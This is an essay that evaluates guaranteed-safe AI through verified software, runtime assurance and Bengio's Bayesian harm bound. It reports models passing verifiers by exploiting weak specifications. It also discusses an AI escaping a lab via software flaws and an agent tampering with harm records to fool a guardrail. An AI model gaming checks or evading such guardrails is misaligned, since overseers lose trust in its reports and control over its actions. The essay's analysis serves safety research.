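Suppose that someone in 2024 expected *P* to be 2028, *M* 2029 and *D* 2033, with two years for installation. Installation would then finish in 2031, two years before *D*. If AI advances faster than expected, *P* might move to 2026, *M* to 2028 and *D* to 2030. The proofs would arrive two years earlier, but installation would finish in 2030, leaving no time to spare. These invented dates show why better provers don't help much when the world models take longer than the proofs.

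The Navier–Stokes result gives some idea of how short the intervals have become. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August 2026, and its agents had the proof by 5 September. Nobody could write a specification for a new use of such a model in eight days, so one would have to exist already. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that keeping AI steerable and accountable "may require more deliberate choices about the pace of progress". A slower pace would move *D* later, which could help gatekeepers more than another improvement in proving.

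Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, once told a reporter that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". After one did, Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quoted him calling it a human triumph and a day for celebration. The complaint that strong provers would come too late to matter has not turned out to be right, at least in this case.

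AI may speed up the modelling as well. If it does, advocates could reasonably wait a little longer before building large systems, but they should say how long. The researchers of 2024 gave a rough date for the proofs that turned out to be about right. A similar forecast for world models might be that by the end of 2027, engineers will have audited an AI-written model of a particular power grid, and the grid will have stayed within the model's limits for three months.

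## Software written by AI and proved correct

Verified software is easier to test today than anything else that advocates of guaranteed safe AI have offered. A programming language already supplies most of the world model, so software does not need a new forecast. Outsiders can download the program and its proof and rerun the check.

### What it cost before AI

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that about 8,700 lines of C in the seL4 microkernel behave as an abstract specification describes, whatever the input. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which decides what memory and hardware each program may use. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and several hundred lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed some of these assumptions, for example by proving that the compiled program matches the C on one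 type of processor.

The original proof took about 20 person-years, or roughly one working day for every two lines of C, including time spent on tools that other projects could reuse. It had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that published projects commonly have 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code.

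DARPA, the US defence research agency, then paid for a test against professional attackers through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Engineers rebuilt the software of a quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, seL4 separated the flight controls from less trusted software, such as the camera's. DARPA gave the attackers control of the less trusted software and several weeks to reach the flight controls. They failed because the engineers had verified the code that kept the two separate, although they had not verified everything on board.

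Ammann cites seL4 and HACMS as precedents for guaranteed safe AI. She also concedes that such work had been too labour-intensive to spread.

### Vericoding

AI might remove that obstacle. In vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, and an AI returns a program with a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. Tegmark contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which people ask an AI for software in plain English and hope it works. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 specifications in three languages to measure how well AI models can do vericoding.

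One task is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The specification requires that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, so does the output, and that the output's value is the sum of the two input values. A tester could try 3 + 1 and 7 + 12, but the proof must cover every pair of lists, however long. The specification doesn't restrict speed or method, so an AI may convert both lists to ordinary numbers, add them and convert the result back.

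The AI fills in the blanks for the code and the proof. A script then looks for known ways of cheating, such as inserting the Lean keyword that stands for a missing proof. The language's checker also tests the file. If something fails, the AI gets the error messages and tries again, up to a total of five attempts on most tasks.

Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models. Between them, the models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent respectively. Dafny and Verus pass routine steps to an automatic solver, although Verus also has to deal with machine details such as numbers that overflow. In Lean, the AI had to supply more of the proof, but anyone checking the result has to trust less software.

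Tegmark gave the same three percentages in a short talk in November 2025, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, like Goldhaber and Omohundro's post. He also said that the success rate on an easier task, proving things about existing code, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 96 per cent combines results from several models, whereas the 68 per cent is for one. The best single model had reached 89 per cent, which is still fast progress.

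Passing the verifier did not always mean that a program solved the intended problem. When the team inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. Tan trained models on tasks with such flaws, rewarding them for Dafny programs that passed the verifier, and the pass rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent. A proof checker is hard to cheat, as Dalrymple argues, but some of the models passed by exploiting gaps in the specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the faulty tasks, a longer form of training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to only 31.1 per cent.

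### The scores in 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), another thesis from Tegmark's group, retested 423 of the Lean tasks in May, choosing groups with better specifications. Other researchers had begun to set harder problems. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write and verify whole code repositories, averaging 63 specifications each. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026), from the company Astrio Labs, used 100 unfinished proofs from existing repositories. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) used a tool to translate 159 Rust programs into Lean, then asked agents to prove human-written theorems about them.

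| Test | What the AI had to produce | Best single system | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bursuc and colleagues, September 2025, the 423 Lean tasks | Code and proof | GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Yao, May 2026, the same 423 tasks | Code and proof | GPT-5.4 | 95.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, August 2026 | Code and proofs for 43 repositories | GPT-5.5 | 27 repositories completed; 87.3% of specifications met |
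| Lwin, October 2026 | Proofs for 100 tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 100 by the benchmark's rules; 96 under stricter rules |
| Li and Wang, November 2026 | Proofs about 159 programs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.0% (89.2% of the smaller programs, 50.0% of the larger) |

Better models account for only part of the jump from 22.5 to 95 per cent. The 2025 scores were also low partly because the models had little help. When Yao used the 2025 method with the model's reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6 per cent of the tasks. With reasoning, a search tool for Lean's mathematical library and up to ten calls to the model per task, it solved 60.3 per cent, and with fifty calls it solved 95 per cent.

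Li and Wang provide cleaner evidence that the models themselves improved. With the same limit of 100 tool calls, Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8 per cent of the theorems and Opus 5.5 proved 73 per cent.

Large programs are still difficult. Ten of the repositories in *Vero* were too hard for every agent. Most of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to meet were in a few repositories, where they depended on facts about the whole program that the agent never worked out. Each agent had only 90 minutes, and newer models have appeared since, so these scores probably already understate what agents can do. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. Those programs were correct, but a customer who cared about speed would have had to include a speed requirement in the specification.

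None of these benchmarks came with a target score and a date, so they measure progress but are not milestones. Bursuc and colleagues came closest to setting a milestone when they wrote that they expected the score on one especially hard group of Lean tasks, then 7.6 per cent, to "improve significantly over the next two years". They did not say how large an improvement would count as significant, and Yao left that group out of the retest.

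### The Signal project

Tegmark also announced in his talk that his team was verifying Signal, an encrypted messaging app, which would be "the first ever formally verified messaging app". He did not give a date or say which properties the proofs would cover.

The second omission matters more. A messaging app needs arithmetic for its encryption, a protocol for exchanging keys, and a lot of code to store and display messages. It all runs on a phone's operating system. Even a complete proof of the arithmetic would not prevent a bug elsewhere in the app from sending a photograph to the wrong contact.

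The group's published work in 2026 is about the arithmetic. Tan built a benchmark from an effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography that Signal uses. AI's preliminary results on it were weak as of May, according to Tan. Those results are limited evidence of what a frontier model could do in December, because scores on other benchmarks rose a lot in between. But they suggest that in May, AI alone was a long way from verifying the Signal app.

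Proving Signal correct could easily become a testable milestone. Signal's code is public, so if Tegmark named the components to verify, the theorems to prove and a deadline, anyone could check whether the team had met it.

### An attack on a verified library

Benchmarks don't show how a finished program stands up to someone who wants to break it. For one verified program, there is an answer. Between February and April 2026, Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, used Claude to build lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with the AI. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

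decompress(compress(data)) = data.

In a presentation that June, Lean (2026) described the conversion as autonomous and added that the new library had passed the test suite.

The theorem guarantees less than it seems to. A compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, so users need other theorems and tests to know that lean-zip makes files smaller or follows the zlib format. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed, while an attacker is more likely to send a file that no compressor would produce.

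*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment with such files. The researcher first removed the proofs and documentation to hide that the code was verified. A Claude agent then fuzzed the library, which means running it on many odd or broken inputs to find failures. In 105,823,818 runs over about 19 hours, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found two bugs outside the verified code, and a 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger either one.

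One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about that part. It used the size listed in the file for its contents without checking it. If the listed size was several exabytes, the program tried to allocate more memory than the machine had and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24 bytes of memory. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far past the end of them. Proofs in Lean rely on the assumption that the runtime is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have ruled this out.

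The absence of memory errors in 105 million runs is impressive, but the proofs may not be the main reason for it. Lean is designed so that ordinary programs cannot write outside their own memory, even if no one has proved anything about them. To learn what the proofs added, someone would have to fuzz an unverified Lean version of zlib and compare the results.

### The libcrux dispute

Critics of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company CE Labs, went further and claimed to have found errors in the formal work itself. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* presents their case. The firm, which audits cryptography, had published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries on 5 February 2026. In one, a 32-bit counter returned to zero after reaching its maximum. The software would then reuse a value meant to be used only once, which can let an attacker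 read or forge messages.

CE Labs replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. It traced one fault to a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. It also closed Symbolic Software's proposed fixes and accused the firm of bad faith, but Symbolic Software says CE Labs' chief executive merged the same fixes days later.

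CE Labs had also written that it would be very interested to hear of a bug that verification should have caught. Symbolic Software responded with three errors, two of them in the formal specification of ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

One of these is a rounding mistake. To decompress a number *y* that is *d* bits long, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2ᵈ and rounds the result. A programmer can round a division to the nearest whole number by first adding half the divisor, which here is 2ᵈ⁻¹. The specification added 1664 instead, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of 0.

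The program that people run gets this right. An attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake, but the build settings made the checker accept that part without proof. The third error was a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits, which can be as large as 4095, always fit into a single bit. The build also accepted this lemma by default, and the project's documentation listed the module as fully verified.

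CE Labs has a reasonable defence, since it had distinguished verified from unverified code and none of the three later errors is a fault in the running program. But Symbolic Software is right about the main issue, which is that code isn't verified unless someone has checked it against a correct specification. It could find no automated build that had ever run the full check.

The episode is embarrassing for verified software, but it also shows that outsiders can check claims that software has been proved correct, and can refute false ones more easily than most claims about the safety of an AI model. The critics needed only public files, and any reader can confirm that half of 1664 is 832.

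### What else a proof takes for granted

Lean can print the axioms a theorem depends on, which makes some hidden assumptions easy to find. Lwin used this feature to audit the 100 repository proofs. Claude Opus 5, working without Lwin's added tools, passed all 100 under the benchmark's rules, but only 89 when the audit rejected proofs that relied on unfinished lemmas or on trust in Lean's compiler. The AI did not necessarily introduce these assumptions, since its proofs could inherit them from the repository.

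Lwin's system also checks whether the AI has changed the meaning of a word. In Lean's library, the greatest element of a set must belong to the set, and no other element may be larger. If an AI redefines "greatest" to mean only that the element belongs to the set, a theorem about the greatest element keeps the same wording but becomes much easier to prove.

Trusting the compiler is risky. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a mismatch between Lean's logical definition of how to extract part of a text string and the compiled code that does it. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole original. Together, these results produce a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's core proof checker was not at fault, and the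 list of axioms showed that the "proof" relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the underlying memory problem in about three hours and the mismatch within five days.

Researchers make other assumptions deliberately. Computers round most fractions, but Li and Wang treated them as exact to make the proofs manageable, and in many cases they also ignored the limits on the size of whole numbers. These simplifications are sensible in a study of algorithms. But the theorems are about slightly different programs from the Rust ones an engineer would deploy, so they do not rule out rounding errors or overflow.

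### Software security as a safety milestone

Hatfield-Dodds said that software security was not really an AI safety agenda, but added that it could of course be part of one. The remaining dispute is over how much of the danger from AI depends on insecure software.

Ammann thinks a lot of it does. An AI trying to copy itself out of a laboratory would look for software flaws to exploit, as would a criminal using AI to attack a power grid. Tools that find bugs are as useful to attackers as to defenders, but a proof that a certain kind of bug is absent helps only the defenders. She therefore thinks verification could end the contest between them, whereas better bug-finding would only give defenders a small advantage. The threat has grown since she wrote. Tan cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating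 system and web browser.

A commenter on Ammann's essay also raised the risk of theft. If a company built a well-behaved AI powerful enough to help slow dangerous development elsewhere, a government that stole a copy could use it to speed that development up. The commenter thought no leading laboratory was close to being able to stop a determined state.

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter on formal methods and AI security and helped build the vericoding benchmark, concedes more to Hatfield-Dodds. Dougherty accepts that secure infrastructure is a public good whether or not anyone worries about AI, but argues that the prospect of superhuman AI could justify a level of security that would otherwise cost too much. An escaped AI might find it harder to take over if the power grid were that secure. Dougherty also describes a researcher who works on keeping untrusted AI under control and whose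 plans depend heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. The researcher asked Dougherty to make sure that SSH wasn't broken, which is a small, definite job that AI safety researchers want done.

Dougherty sees verified software as one more imperfect layer of defense, because an attacker can always look for a route that the specification leaves out, and isn't trying to prove that an AI is correct. In late 2025 Dougherty dropped "guaranteed safe AI" from the newsletter's name, partly because "guarantee" suggests something stronger than one layer of defense.

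Dougherty also wants gatekeepers that let an AI affect the world only through verified code, but expects this to work mainly for pure functions, which compute an answer and do nothing else. Dougherty thinks that specifying programs that act on the outside world is still far off. A pure function can sort a hospital's records but can't send an email or move money, so for now the plan leaves out much of what people want from AI agents.

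These replies make a good case that software security belongs in an AI safety portfolio, but they don't show that it covers most of the danger. An AI can get into a system without exploiting a bug if it persuades an employee to share a password, or if it already has one because its job requires it.

### One component or the whole?

Verified software mostly tests one part of guaranteed safe AI, the verifier. Frontier models can now produce proofs about real programs, and outsiders can check those proofs. The work takes much less human labour than it did for seL4. Anyone who denied in 2024 that this would happen soon was wrong.

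This work also tests specifications, with less encouraging results. People wrote a theorem about compression that a program could satisfy without compressing anything, and a formal version of ML-KEM that disagreed with the published standard. Both specifications were much easier to write than one requiring that an AI not harm anyone, because an official document or an existing program already described what the software should do.

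Software is the easiest possible test of a world model. For a program, the world model consists of the rules of the programming language and whatever the proof assumes about the compiler, the runtime and the hardware. The bug in Lean's runtime was a failure of the world model, since the real machine did something that the model ruled out. A fuzzer exposed the bug within a day, and a programmer can repair it for every Lean user at once. Nobody can run a power grid or a hospital 105 million times overnight to look for mistakes in its model. The proofs also don't provide the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues set out to provide, which is a limit on the probability that someone comes to harm.

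In his talk, Tegmark wants people to stop planning to deploy their most powerful neural networks and instead have those networks write their knowledge into verified programs. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can extract this way. If he is right, verifying software could become most of the work of making AI safe.

The vericoding scores do not test the conjecture, because the benchmark tasks involve algorithms that people already know how to specify. A real test would require an AI to write a verified program that matches neural networks at something only they do well. If the task were recognising a pedestrian in the rain, someone would first have to write a formal definition of a pedestrian.

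## Demonstrations in small, fully modelled settings

Physical systems, unlike programs, have no ready-made world model, so researchers trying to prove things about them usually start with a toy domain. A proof about a toy domain can be easy to check, but it is much harder to work out what it implies about systems that nobody can model completely.

### A room with a limit of 25 degrees

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of a room, and the specification is that the room never gets hotter than 25 degrees. In the world model, the temperature changes at each step by the controller's action plus a disturbance, which stands for sunlight, visitors and anything else outside the controller's power:

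next temperature = temperature + action + disturbance.

The engineers don't know the disturbance, but they assume it always lies between −0.5 and +0.5 degrees. When the room is at or below 23 degrees, the controller may heat it by at most 1 degree. Above 23, the controller must cool it by 1 degree. The room starts at 20.

If the room is at 23 degrees or below, the next temperature is at most 23 + 1 + 0.5 = 24.5. If it is between 23 and 24.5, the next temperature is at most 24.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 24. So a room that starts at or below 24.5 degrees stays at or below 24.5, which is half a degree under the limit of 25.

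Anyone can check this proof immediately. It covers infinitely many sequences of disturbances and every controller that follows the two rules, including a neural network that nobody understands. But the specification only limits heat, so a controller that let the pipes freeze would also meet it.

Now suppose the disturbance can reach 2 degrees, perhaps because forty people come in for a meeting. From 23 degrees, the room can hit 26 in one step. If the disturbance stays at 2, the room warms by another degree each step even with the cooling on. The arithmetic in the proof is still right, but the guarantee fails because the model was wrong.

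The engineers can work out how large an error they can tolerate. The same two calculations show that the room stays at or below 25 degrees as long as the disturbance never exceeds 1 degree. They can test that limit by logging the temperature and subtracting the controller's action from each change, since a single remainder of 1.1 degrees would refute it.

Confirming that the disturbance stays within 1 degree takes longer. If each step lasts a minute, 3,000 readings take about two days. If none exceeds 1 degree, the 3/*n* rule shows only that the disturbance exceeds that limit in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 steps. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about three days in four would include at least one breach. Readings from two mild days are also weak evidence about the disturbance during a heatwave.

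### An untrusted controller with a way back

Cooling the room obviously brings its temperature back down. For more complicated systems, engineers often use a simplex architecture, which combines an unverified advanced controller, a backup controller, and a decision module that switches to the backup before it is too late to recover. In the classical version, engineers verify the backup and the decision module in advance.

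American F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind, called Auto GCAS, since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot and performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) reports that engineers disagree about backups. Some put most of the burden of proof on the backup and the switching logic, while others want a design that is safe even if the backup is faulty.

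Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, presented a design that tolerates a faulty backup controller. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The backup then proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the system can safely remain indefinitely, such as parked at the side of the road. The decision module uses a model of the system to check the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last stored plan.

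The system is safe because the module always holds a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. Dalrymple proposed a similar arrangement for power grids. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists a main controller, a monitor and a backup as something the programme might certify in later applications.

Checking at every step can also give the controller more freedom. In the room example, cooling indefinitely is a safe plan from any temperature up to 25. So a decision module could allow any action that keeps the next temperature at or below 25 in the worst case. The controller could then heat by a full degree at 23.5, where the fixed rule would have required cooling.

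A module that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also tested how well the architecture works. They simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which engineers had mostly analysed with only two aircraft.

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them pass 175 feet apart, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-box simplex, set to maintain 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone let two collide, while black-box simplex kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. It also interfered less. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours.

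A margin of half a foot is possible only because the simulated aircraft move exactly as the decision module predicts. With real aircraft, the module would have to allow for gusts. Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty to a simpler test with seven robots, and the check still took only about 2 milliseconds.

Simulation speed could be a bigger problem for the aircraft. A laptop simulated each one about 55 times faster than real time, so the same processor would simulate fifteen of them less than four times faster than real time. Checking a minute ahead would take about 16 seconds, but the aircraft need a new command every two seconds. The architecture would remain safe by following its stored plan, but it would often not use the advanced controller.

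### Learned certificates

Instead of checking a new plan at every step, engineers can try to prove once that the system never reaches an unsafe state. They often use a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions for some levels *γ* ≤ *δ* < *η*:

- *B* is at most *γ* in every starting state.
- *B* is at least *η* in every unsafe state.
- If *B* is at most *δ* now, it is at most *δ* at the next step.

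A system that meets these conditions starts below *δ* and can never reach *η*. For the room, *B* can be the temperature itself, with *γ* = 20, *δ* = 24.5 and *η* = 25.

Nobody can guess such a function for a power grid, so researchers train a neural network to act as *B* and penalise it wherever it breaks a condition. A separate check then establishes whether the finished network meets the conditions, so they don't have to trust the training.

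Similar certificates can limit a probability. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a function that is never negative, falls on average as the system runs, and is at least *β* in every unsafe state. If it is at most 1 at the start, then

Pr(the system reaches its goal before an unsafe state) ≥ 1 − 1/*β*.

By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays games that are never in the gambler's favour has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever holding £10,000. To prove the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification this way, the function would have to be at least 10,000 in every unsafe state.

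The conditions are hard to check everywhere, because with ten test points for each variable, a system with 100 variables has 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) avoided testing every combination for monotone systems, where a higher value now never leads to a lower value later. Some traffic models are monotone, since more cars on the road now never mean fewer later. If the certificate is monotone too, the extreme cases in any box of states are at its lowest and highest corners, so checking those corners covers the whole box.

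The largest test had 13,659 oscillators, connected like the nodes in a model of the European transmission grid. The certificate showed that a controller can keep every oscillator's angle at or below 22.5 degrees if they all start at or below 11.25 degrees. Finding the certificate took 13 minutes and 13,666 queries to a simulator. One rival method had not finished after 12 hours, and another ran out of memory because it needed at least about 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ samples.

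The comparison slightly favours the new method because the rival methods do not use monotonicity. On the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard model of interacting populations, both rivals succeeded with two variables and failed with three. The new method took about ten seconds with 100 variables. This shows how much computation a correct assumption about structure can save, but engineers must know that the real system has that structure. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, though the resulting bounds may be loose.

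The oscillators are also much simpler than a grid. The controller has a separate input for each one, whereas a real operator cannot adjust every node at will. Work on more realistic electrical problems tends to involve smaller systems. In *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks*, Pantazis, Boelen and Chong (2026) allowed for attackers who tamper with both sensors and equipment, and tested their method on a network with five customers.

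| Work | Simulated system | Size | What the proof guarantees | Comparison or test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mehmood and colleagues, 2021 | F-16s crossing a circle | 15 aircraft, 240 variables | Aircraft stay 1,500 feet apart | Neural networks alone let two collide |
| Alavi and colleagues, 2026 | Oscillators connected like a European grid | 13,659 variables | A controller can keep every angle at or below 22.5 degrees | Neither rival method finished |
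| Alavi and colleagues, 2026 | Motorway traffic | 1,000 variables | No section passes its density limit, for any allowed inflow | Neither rival method finished |
| Pantazis and colleagues, 2026 | Voltage control under attack | 5 customers | Voltages and equipment stay within limits under the modelled attacks | Simulations agreed with the theory |

No one has tested any of these guarantees on a real aircraft, road or grid. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) lists barrier functions among the methods that could help bring clean energy onto the grid, but adds that researchers still need to learn how they interact with grid dynamics and power markets.

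### When the world departs from the model

A certificate may be valid when engineers install a system and fail later because the surroundings change. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA theory project on supermartingale certificates, which are functions that fall on average as a system runs. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor that tracks a system in use and raises an alarm when its certificate no longer seems to hold.

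In one example, a robot starts 10 units from its target. At each step, it moves forward by 0.01 or, with probability 1/4, slips back by 0.01. Its average gain per step is 0.005, exactly what the certificate requires. The real robot reaches a hill that the model left out, where it slips more often. A single slip there doesn't show that the model is wrong, because the robot also slips on flat ground.

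The monitor starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that the robot will slip. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the bets are fair, and the monitor has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 units, however long it runs. Setting the alarm at 100 units therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 1 per cent.

If the chance of a slip jumps to one half, a monitor that bets everything each time will typically reach a wealth of 100 in about 35 steps. It multiplies its wealth by 1.75 after a slip and by 0.75 after a forward step.

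Giacobbe and colleagues report that their monitor detected changed conditions well on standard benchmarks. But their theorem limits only false alarms, and missed alarms usually matter more for safety. The monitor also needs time to gather evidence. That delay does no harm over thirty-five slow steps on a hill, but an alarm could come too late in the room, where the temperature went from 23 degrees to 26 in one step.

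### What ARIA's application teams were asked to do

ARIA's nine application teams could have tried such methods on real problems in areas including energy networks, clinical trials and telecoms, but ARIA dropped the phase in which they would have done so. In the first phase, the teams were to write simplified versions of concrete problems as benchmarks for the whole programme.

Neither the energy nor the telecoms teams seem to have published a technical paper by December 2026. This is weak evidence about the methods, since the teams' main job was to set the problems. If ARIA published the benchmarks, other researchers could test frontier models on them, and the results would be more informative than results on problems that a method's own developers chose.

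### A bound on harm when the right model is unknown

The methods described so far all start from a single world model or simulator. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) sought a bound that holds when nobody knows which model is right. Their system keeps a list of theories about the world and updates the probability of each one as data comes in.

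They compare the list to a committee on which one unidentified member has the correct theory. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the correct member may lose. The committee can be more cautious by adopting the highest estimate of harm that any plausible member gives. It will then never underestimate the danger, as long as it still considers the correct member plausible. In symbols, the bound is

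Pr(harm under the true theory) ≤ max over plausible theories *i* of Pr(harm under theory *i*).

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, this holds at every step and for every action the AI might propose. To find the plausible theories, the system ranks all theories by their current probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least *α* times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound requires *α* to be smaller than *δ* times the true theory's starting probability.

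The proof uses the same inequality that applied to the gambler and the monitor. As data comes in, the reciprocal of the true theory's probability does not rise on average. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below *δ* times its starting value is at most *δ*. Unless that happens, its probability stays above *α* and the system keeps it.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start, with a probability above zero, and that the system calculates all the probabilities exactly. Developers don't have to write a formal safety specification, but they need a process that produces information about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that process to future work.

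In the room, the list might contain two initially equally likely theories. Disturbances are spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 degrees under the mild theory, and between −2 and +2 under the wild theory. If the room is at 23 degrees, heating it by 1 is safe under the mild theory but has a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding 25 under the wild one. With *δ* at 1 per cent, *α* has to be just under 0.005. At first both theories are plausible, so the system blocks the heating. Every disturbance smaller than half a degree is four times as likely under the mild theory. After four such disturbances, the wild theory's probability is down to 1 in 257, and the system allows the heating.

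Rare dangers are much harder to rule out. Suppose a third theory starts out equally likely. Under it, the disturbance is usually mild, but once in a thousand steps a heater jams and adds 2 degrees. Ordinary readings fit this theory almost as well as the mild one, so the system would need about 5,700 of them before it dropped the theory. That caution is reasonable, but if nobody had included a jammed heater among the theories, no number of ordinary readings would add it.

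### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bound on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts. There are ten levers, each with ten features that are either present or absent. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay, so there are 1,024 theories, one for each possible list. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the levers that pay best are also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the team ran 10,000 games.

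A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit. One version uses the new bound as its estimate. Another averages the estimates of all the theories, weighted by each theory's probability. A third uses the true theory, which the other two are not given.

When *α* was close to 0, the guardrail based on the bound blocked almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. When *α* was close to 1, it blocked very few levers, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse.

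This result is disappointing for the bound because the guarantee applies only when *α* is so small that the agent can do very little. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee at 99 per cent confidence needs *α* to be below about 0.00001, and above 1/1,024 the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates were high enough more often than the theorem requires, but for levers with a true 50 per cent chance of exploding, a large *α* usually gave an estimate that was too low.

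With a limit of 10 per cent per turn, the cheating guardrail often let the machine explode, even though it had access to the true risk. A 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Any gatekeeper that judges actions one at a time therefore needs a limit far below the total risk that people are willing to accept.

### From the bandit to Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail for AI agents that do pursue goals. The oracle paper has seven authors, four of whom now list LawZero as an affiliation. From that paper LawZero has a theorem, public code and the bandit experiment, but these are still far from a guardrail for a frontier model.

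Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The system has to avoid being so cautious that it is useless. It also has to estimate the probabilities of theories efficiently, find a plausible pessimistic theory quickly, work with theories that describe only part of the world, and turn descriptions of harm in ordinary language into something it can calculate. It has to allow for errors in its own estimates, including errors that an agent has learned to exploit.

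They also discuss an agent that tampers with the records of harm. The theories "harm has happened" and "someone has recorded harm" predict the same data until the first time the records are wrong. The system therefore can't determine from data alone which theory it should use to judge harm. With a small enough *α*, it would very probably keep both, and it could then block the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

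LawZero could turn any of these problems into a testable milestone. For example, it could choose a task with millions of possible theories, set a limit on harm and a minimum reward, and say when its guardrail would meet both. The result would show whether the bound can be useful and valid at the same time, which the bandit experiment did not show.

### What closed domains can say about open ones

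The critics already accept that proofs can work in well-understood domains, so another success there should not change their minds much. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a demonstration on a simulated grid has a 95 per cent chance of working if the methods will eventually extend to open domains, and a 90 per cent chance if they won't. If the sceptic starts out 50 per cent confident that the methods will extend, a success should raise that confidence to only 51 per cent. A failure would be more informative, lowering it to 33 per cent.

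Some of the mathematics carries over to new domains. The proofs about the room and the aircraft do not depend on what the variables stand for, and Alavi and colleagues showed that a large number of variables need not be an obstacle. But for each new domain, a team has to write a new list of unsafe states and gather new evidence that the model fits.

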